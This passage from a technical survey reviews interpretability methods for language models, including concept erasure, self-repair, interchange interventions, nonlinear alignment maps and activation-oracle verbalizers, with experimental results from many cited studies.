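| Coarse part of speech | Nullspace | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
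| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Nullspace projection failed the random-direction control for two of the three properties, while mean projection and LEACE passed it for all three. The pattern was the same when BERT could not see the word it had to predict. Removing dependency labels now has a measurable effect, which the original experiment could not separate from general damage. But dependency labels and parts of speech are closely related, so some of this effect may come from removing part-of-speech information.

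The size of an effect still depends on the method. In the original study, which used nullspace projection, erasing coarse part of speech lowered BERT's score by 28 points more than random removal did. The difference was only 7 points with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from other information that nullspace projection destroyed. But 4 points could be too low, because LEACE leaves nonlinear information that BERT's output layer can use.

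Each of these edits changes a single layer, and later layers may rebuild the property. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased part of speech at every layer, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next, fitted it again there, and so on. In the language model LLaMA 7B, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear method, which does not adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24.

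Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part of speech. But in Pythia 12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 a model could get from word frequencies alone. Losing part of speech seems unlikely by itself to make a model worse than one that ignores context, so even these edits probably broke something else.

### Frozen and retrained readouts

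After removing a property, an experimenter can test the original readout on the edited activations, which can show what information it was using. Training a new readout on those activations shows whether the property can still be decoded from them.

In the XOR network, LEACE replaces *s* with its average, ½, and leaves *a* and *b* alone.

| Readout | Answer after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Frozen lookup readout | ½ on every input |
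| Frozen recomputing readout | Correct on every input |
| Retrained logistic probe | ½ on every input |
| Retrained nonlinear readout | Correct on every input |

Retraining hides the difference between the two frozen readouts. Even if the original was a lookup readout, a new nonlinear readout will succeed because it can learn to compute the answer from *a* and *b*.

However, a frozen readout's failure shows which route it used only if the edit leaves the other routes intact. LEACE, like nullspace projection, blocks every linear route at once. In the version of the network that also stores *c* = *a* AND *b*, a linear readout can recompute the XOR as *a* + *b* − 2*c*. Because *c* is correlated with the XOR, LEACE changes it too, to (*a* + *b*)/2 − ¼. The recomputing readout then outputs ½ on every input, just as a lookup readout does.

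In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between whether the target network already uses a property and whether more training could teach it to. Someone who wants to explain a trained model needs to know the first, not the second.

Refitting a classifier after erasure can change the results a lot. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. They measured accuracy and the gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions. With the original classifier, erasure lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, presumably because the new classifier used other information related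 to gender.

Conversely, a frozen probe can fail while the information is still easy to read. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty on what a probe detected in their activations. In some experiments the original probe became much less accurate, but a new linear probe could still find the property. When they used LEACE in training image classifiers, a quadratic readout could sometimes recover information that remained, much as *ab* reveals the XOR.

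Blocking nonlinear readouts as well would require a much more destructive edit. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a property harder to recover as it keeps fewer dimensions. In the XOR network, stopping every possible readout requires destroying information about *a* or *b* too. The recomputing readout then also fails, so the test can no longer distinguish it from the lookup readout.

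### When later layers compensate

Even an edit that removes exactly the right information may barely affect the network's output, because later layers can make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, with that layer's output on other prompts.

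In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made attention layer 20 support the model's answer more strongly. Other layers that normally reduce support for the leading answer reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the support that the answer had lost. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout because it trains models to work with parts missing.

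Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction.

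Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation, which rescales the final activation. Removing a head's output usually makes that activation smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this explains up to about 30% of self-repair.

Another cause of self-repair is that some components routinely oppose others. If one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the first also stops the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this accounts for self-repair more generally. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they gradually weakened and reversed a signal instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A network can therefore compensate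 for damage without detecting it.

Self-repair can distort a comparison between a network and a readout. A readout attached to the edited layer receives the damaged activation, but the network's output also depends on later layers that compensate for the damage. The readout's answer may then change while the network's stays the same, which wrongly suggests that the network was not using the information. One remedy is to find the backup components, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does by removing the main components and then identifying which previously weak ones have become important.

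### Completeness against selectivity

Canby and colleagues measured how well different edits avoid removing too little or too much. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". The target property was the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys".

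To score the edits, they trained separate validation probes for both properties. For an edit that gives the subject a new number, completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output and the intended value. For a removal, the intended output is 50% singular and 50% plural, and the distance is doubled so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in the output of the other property's probe, measured as a share of the largest possible shift. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (*C*) and selectivity (*S*), 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), which is low if either score is low.

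Each method has a setting for the strength of the edit. Turning it up eventually lowered selectivity, so Canby and colleagues compared the methods at their most reliable settings in BERT's last layer:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | New value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | New value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
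| AutoAttack | New value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | New value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Nullspace projection | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and nullspace projection used the same classifiers, so their scores differ because AlterRep replaces a property's value, while nullspace projection removes it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because every sentence's subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on activations like those that removal produces.

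The completeness score may also understate how much of a property an edit removes. Suppose that after an edit, the validation probe gives "singular" a probability of 90% for every sentence. Its output no longer reveals anything about the subject, but the edit's completeness is only 0.2. A low score can therefore result from the frozen probe being confidently wrong about half the sentences, even if the property is gone.

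No method was reliable at every layer. The three nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. In most settings Canby and colleagues tried, more reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more often, so a small effect on behaviour may be due to a poor edit. A newer method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most of the grammatical tests.

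## When a successful swap misleads, 2023 to 2025

A poor edit can hide a network's use of a property, but a successful edit can also mislead. When researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another and the network gives the predicted answer, they usually conclude that this part held the variable. Work published between 2023 and 2025 found several ways this conclusion can be wrong. The swap may open a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use, the function that decides what to swap may do the computing itself, or the swap may create an activation that no input produces.

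### A direction made of two useless halves

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions along which swaps have the predicted effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that DAS can find a direction that combines two others, neither of which carries the property to the output. One varies with the property, but later layers don't use it. The other could affect the output but is "dormant", meaning its value is nearly the same on every ordinary input.

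Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the property, and later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but the network's answer would change if it became 1. The only activations that occur are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). To swap along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter calculates

*h*′ = *h<sub>b</sub>* + (*v*·*h<sub>s</sub>* − *v*·*h<sub>b</sub>*) *v*,

where *h<sub>b</sub>* is the base activation and *h<sub>s</sub>* the source. For the diagonal direction, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, copying from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) adds (1, 1) to the base. The result is (0, 1), so the dormant number is now 1.

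| Copied from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) | Result | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | No |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | No |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |

Makelov and colleagues also built a small network in which such a swap works perfectly. For an input *x*, the activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals *x*. Only the third number carries *x* to the output. Yet if we take the run on 1 and replace its component along the diagonal of the first two numbers with the one from the run on 5, the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

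This could also make us misjudge a readout. A readout that reports the third number, which the network really uses, would still answer 1 after this swap. Because its answer would differ from the network's, we might wrongly conclude that it reads something else.

### Swapping name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues expected to find such directions in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of language models. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers computes a hidden activation of 3,072 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix to get an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on later computation.

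The test used unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to earlier work, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Preference is measured by the difference between the two names'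 scores, so removing more than 100% of it means that the average preference reversed.

| What is copied | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its ignored part | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
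| Entire activation | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(Later layers as a whole ignore no part of the residual stream, so there "ignored" means ignored by the three main heads that copy the name.)

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and copying the entire MLP activation slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that these directions don't depend on anything the layer has learned.

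They found the same pattern in a larger model, GPT2-XL, when they tried to change its answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This may explain why a well-known method for rewriting facts in a model's weights works even at layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, the method's edits were very similar to changing the activation along a direction of this kind.

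### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers behind DAS responded in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger is also an author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

The reply treats the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because only 4.2% of answers switched, whereas DAS had reached about 85% in the price comparisons with Alpaca. The other measure can exaggerate an effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the preference but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that networks often spread a signal over several components, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

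Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the Eiffel Tower experiment was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the names experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

Their more basic objection is that even a good direction can have a part that later layers ignore, because natural activations vary in those dimensions too. They apply the test to the third number in the small network. When the ignored part of its direction is removed, swapping 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of only 1.8, 20% of the full effect. However, the remaining direction is shorter than length 1, and rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the misleading diagonal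 direction, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. The small network is therefore too simple for this test to distinguish the two directions.

The two sides also disagree about how to describe what happens. If the numbers in the two-number example are *u* and *w*, both *u* + *w* and *u* − *w* vary with the property, and later layers read half the difference between them, which is *w*. We could describe the activation as containing two signals that always cancel out, and the diagonal swap as changing one of them so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely that networks contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

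Whichever description is better, a swap along one direction should not be the only evidence. Copying the entire component and removing the ignored part are both checks that take little compute. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, since all information at a given position passes through it.

### When the map does the computing

DAS rotates activations before swapping coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the alignment map, φ, can be any invertible function. The edited activation is then

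*h*′ = φ⁻¹(*P*₀φ(*h<sub>b</sub>*) + *P*₁φ(*h<sub>s</sub>*)),

where *P*₁ again keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and *P*₀ keeps the others.

A variant of the XOR network shows the danger. Suppose the middle layer holds only (*a*, *b*), and the last layer works out the XOR from them. Someone wrongly believes that the middle layer already stores the XOR, and chooses the map

φ(*a*, *b*) = (*a*, *a* XOR *b*), with φ⁻¹(*a*, *s*) = (*a*, *a* XOR *s*).

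To copy the supposed XOR from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0), the swap first applies φ to both, which gives (1, 0) for the source and (1, 1) for the base. Copying the second coordinate changes the base to (1, 0), and φ⁻¹ turns this into the activation (1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as predicted. The output matches the prediction for all 16 pairs of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, even though φ, not the middle layer, computed the XOR.

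A readout that recomputes the XOR from *a* and *b* would also answer 0 after this swap. Its score would make it seem to look up a stored value, even though no such value exists.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for *any* algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
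3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map recover the input from the activation and compute any variable the algorithm uses. The third lets it produce an edited activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. Pimentel and colleagues' earlier argument about mutual information also relies on the second assumption.

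### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them. They returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. When they used rotations, the IIA for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply at the network's third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons are no longer stored there. But IIA was close to 100% at every layer with a flexible nonlinear map. The most complex map reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

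They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the ones about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses the name to predict. Nonlinear maps achieved perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size, even though the two smallest models cannot do the task after training. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task.

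In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, while the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

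Sutter and colleagues compare this to the earlier debate about powerful probes, which can learn the task themselves. Replacing the probe with an intervention does not remove the problem if researchers use a powerful map to choose the intervention. They can restrict the map to rotations, but then they must assume that the network stores the variable linearly, which may be one of the things they wanted to find out.

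Testing on new kinds of input can show that some of these maps are misleading. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map's IIA was low, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names. But their other maps worked on new examples, so good performance on new data isn't enough to rule out a misleading map. Fitting the same map to an untrained network also helps. If the map does about as well there, a high score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

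A stricter definition might rule out some of these matches. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which notion of causal abstraction suits which situation. They propose a notion that requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to a part of the network, in addition to the usual agreement between interventions.

### Activations that no input produces

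A swap can also mislead when the map is only a rotation, or when there is no map. Grant, Han and colleagues studied whether edited activations resemble the ones networks produce naturally (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). They proved that swapping coordinates always gives a natural activation only if the natural activations form a Cartesian product, meaning that every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others.

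The original XOR network does not meet this condition, because its activation (*a*, *b*, *s*) takes only four of the eight possible combinations. Copying *s* from a run where it has a different value always produces one of the other four.

The same is true of any computed variable if the rest of the activation still identifies the input. We can write the activation as (*r*(*x*), *s*(*x*)), where *s* is the computed variable and *r* is everything else. Swapping *s* from a source input *x<sub>s</sub>* into a base input *x<sub>b</sub>* produces (*r*(*x<sub>b</sub>*), *s*(*x<sub>s</sub>*)). Only *x<sub>b</sub>* gives *r*(*x<sub>b</sub>*), so if *s*(*x<sub>s</sub>*) differs from *s*(*x<sub>b</sub>*), no input could have produced the result.

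Interchange interventions can create activations that no input produces, even in the network with activation (*x*, 0, *x*). The first and third numbers are equal on every input, but copying the third number from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (1, 0, 5). Wu and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that interchange interventions stay, "by construction", among the activations that inputs can produce.

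As long as the network always computes *s* correctly, a lookup readout and a recomputing readout give the same answer on every natural activation, so only an unnatural one can separate them. The swap with the nonlinear φ produced a natural activation, (1, 1), but only because it also changed *b*.

Grant and colleagues measured how three common methods affect activations in large language models and found that all three moved them away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions (which build them from a small number of learned features), and swapping with a version of DAS.

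### When it matters

An unnatural edit is harmless if its unnatural part lies only in directions that the later layers ignore, because that part doesn't affect the output. Other unnatural edits activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on ordinary inputs. The dormant number in the two-number example is one such pathway.

They show how this can happen in a network with four inputs and three hidden units. Each hidden unit outputs zero if its total input is negative, and the network answers "A" if any hidden unit is active.

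| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| The same B after the edit, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It changes the answer to "A" as intended, but through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. The network normally recognises A in another way, even though the experiment seems to confirm that it uses this direction.

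An edit can also have effects that the experiment misses. In an extended version of this network, the edited activation still produces "A" in some contexts, but in others it produces a third answer, "C", that would not normally occur there. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which is rarely possible.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to move the edited activation back towards natural ones. Projecting the edited B activation onto the line between the two natural A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 then switches off, and the network no longer answers "A", which exposes the hidden pathway.

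Another is to penalise unnatural results while learning which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues take natural activations that already have the combination of values the swap is supposed to create, and average them to get a target, *h<sub>CL</sub>*. They then add a penalty based on

½‖*h*′ − *h<sub>CL</sub>*‖² − ½ cos(*h*′, *h<sub>CL</sub>*),

which is lower when the edited activation *h*′ is closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. In the price comparison task with a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without lowering IIA.

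In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with only this kind of penalty, instead of the usual DAS objective, reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% with both objectives. The directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training.

However, the method needs natural examples of the combination it is meant to create. These were scarce even in the price comparison data, and Grant and colleagues had to generate more. To separate the two readouts in the XOR network, we need *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *s* = 0, but no natural example has these values. If we require only *s* = 0, the target is the average of (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which is (½, ½, 0). The penalty would then pull *a* and *b* away from the base input's values, although the test depends on keeping them fixed.

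Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that more natural edits can still activate hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which unnatural edits are harmful. They recommend reporting how far edits move activations and repeating the test in different contexts. For readouts, it would also make sense to try other edits that are about as unnatural but leave *s* unchanged. If those disrupt the readout just as much, its response to a change in *s* is weak evidence of where it gets its answer. Even with this control, a readout that can detect edits would be a problem. The alternative is to change the network or its context so that the network produces the mismatch between *s* and the input without an edit to the activation.

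## Language models as readouts: text-only baselines and mismatched knowledge, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data) can produce such a mismatch. A model fine-tuned on made-up biographies stores facts that nobody could work out from its input. Researchers have used these models to test verbalizers, the language models that serve as readouts.

### How a language model reads an activation

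The simplest method, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), needs no training. It runs the target network on a text and saves one of its activations. It then runs a language model, which can be a copy of the target, on a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is". At a chosen layer, it replaces the activation at X with the saved one, and the remaining layers complete the sentence.

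If the saved activation comes from the word "France", the verbalizer may well answer "Paris" even if the activation only identifies France and the verbalizer supplies the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the replacement can add information, so a right answer does not guarantee that the activation contained it.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trained the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, the target model might be told to act like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone.

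An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on more varied data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the target model on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the ones whose activations it received. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, and 64,000 were questions from LatentQA.

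The oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching question mark:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.

This rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from different layers have the same strength. The oracle then generates its answer like any other language model.

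A verbalizer may also recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text (text inversion), as in Li and colleagues' example of Alice's country. Text inversion can solve many of the yes-or-no tasks when the oracle receives activations from the whole text, so Karvonen and colleagues used more single-activation examples for those questions. Anthropic's summary of the work describes another kind of reader-side inference, in which the target may represent several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish, and the oracle may infer this from those facts.

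### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first checked whether verbalizers need activations to do well on the usual tests. They used six kinds of question, such as what a country's currency is or which sport an athlete plays, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the verbalizer. For the baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

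A verbalizer trained with the LatentQA method had an average accuracy of 0.64, and so did the text-only baseline. Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With another model, Ministral 8B, the trained verbalizer averaged 0.61 and the baseline 0.68.

Next, Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer could recover the text from the activations. They trained a copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct passages from the activations at layer 15. Given the activations from every position, it reproduced the passages nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. From a single activation, the best score was 13. For instance, the model reconstructed the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" with the date September 23, 2003. The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama 3, which received no activations.

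| Question | Trained verbalizer | Original text only | Text reconstructed from all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

These results show that the questions can be answered without the target's activations, but not that the trained verbalizer ignored them. The questions did not name the country or the athlete, so the verbalizer must have used the activations at least to identify the subject. It could then have used either its own knowledge or the target's to answer. Both models were versions of Llama 3 and had learned the same facts, so the scores don't show which it used.

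Although the averages were equal, the trained verbalizer did significantly better than the text-only baseline on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Li and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit penalises the baseline's wordier answers. But that may not explain the gap on the athlete questions, because a model fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions with text in place of activations did even worse on them when it read the reconstructed texts (0.52 on position and 0.39 on sport).

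A fair baseline should have as much relevant training as the verbalizer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched a text-only baseline at about 20 activations and beat it at 50, but that baseline had no special training. In one run, the researchers trained a text-only model on the oracle's tasks and it performed similarly, but they are too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. Even a reliable match would be ambiguous, because a text-only copy of the target can compute the same activations as it reads and might use the same computed variable as the oracle.

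For questions about the input text, deliberately reconstructing the text from activations (text inversion) can work better than asking a verbalizer directly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reconstruct short texts from a single activation, rewarding it for keeping the main idea, names and numbers. A separate model then answered questions from the reconstruction alone. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, this method scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.423 for an activation oracle. People can also check the reconstructed text. However, a high score on such questions shows only that the method recovers information from the input, not that it finds what the target worked out.

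### Facts that only the target has learned

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the verbalizer about one of the six attributes.

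The dataset had three versions. In the first, the attributes were typical for the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked biryani and cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, and Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, the names and attributes were made up, so Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played zephyrball. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin with Llama 3.

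| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled target resembles the XOR network after *s* has been overwritten. The name suggests one answer and the target has learned another, so a readout that guesses from the name can be detected. Li and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the answers about the shuffled target against the original attributes. The trained verbalizer's accuracy on country rose from 0.03 to 0.94, which means it nearly always gave the country that the name suggested. It gave those countries less often (0.72) when the target had actually learned them, so the target's knowledge seems to have contributed little in either case.

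The results with Ministral show that beating a text-only baseline is also not enough to establish that a verbalizer is reading the target's knowledge. With typical attributes, the trained verbalizer got every country right, while the baseline scored 0.03, mostly because it refused to answer or took too long. With shuffled attributes, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 0.01.

Checking whether a verbalizer repeats its answer would not expose this kind of guessing, because a verbalizer that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz may give the same answer every time. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement between 20 sampled answers was the best guide to whether an oracle's free-text answer was right, but that test used secret words planted in the target.

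### What a zero can mean

The zeros for invented attributes are harder to interpret. The target had learned many of these facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with an accuracy of 0.86 for countries and 0.50 for board games. But a model may retrieve a fact only when it needs the fact to continue the text. When the input was "My name is Gravos Brixuna", the activations that the verbalizer received may not have encoded the country, especially in the earliest of the 15 layers over which Li and colleagues averaged. In that case, even a perfect readout would have scored zero.

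A probe can help check whether the activations contained the information, but training one requires several people with each attribute. Li and colleagues therefore invented a larger dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers to each question. They trained probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. Since the attributes were arbitrary, a probe could not infer a new person's country from the name. Accuracy ranged from 0.18 for country to 0.38 for food. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 0.10, and always choosing the most common answer could do better if some were more frequent. With so few test people, the lowest scores are hard to tell from chance, so it is unclear how much of the information the activations contained.

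The verbalizer can also fail to report information that is present in the representations it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, even though linear probes could still detect it in the oracles' own activations. Perhaps these oracles learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout their training and was never the answer.

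The wording of the question matters too. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle read activations from a model that was about to recommend walking. It was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked, with the same activations, whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". The first result alone would suggest that the activations did not contain the recommendation. But the second is not strong evidence that they did, because guessing between two options would be right 8 times on average.

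The wording of a question can override the activations. When Li and colleagues asked the trained verbalizer about the currency of New Zealand and added that it must be the shekel, it answered that the currency was the shekel.

### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by fine-tuning the verbalizer on the larger invented dataset, then giving it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had never seen these facts. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would have scored zero. The trained verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, averaging 0.27, and Patchscopes averaged 0.37. The target could not have supplied the invented words, so they must have come from the verbalizer.

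When the target had also learned the facts, the averages were no higher, at 0.24 for the trained verbalizer and 0.35 for Patchscopes. That test used people the verbalizer had not been trained on, so its results are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, but there is again no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

However, there are at most ten possible answers, so a verbalizer that has learned a list of invented sports will sometimes name the right one by chance. The scores therefore show that it gives answers the target does not have, but they do not show that it remembers which person plays which sport.

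Patchscopes has more chances to be lucky. It produces one output for each layer of the verbalizer, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any of these contained the answer. If each of *n* independent guesses is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

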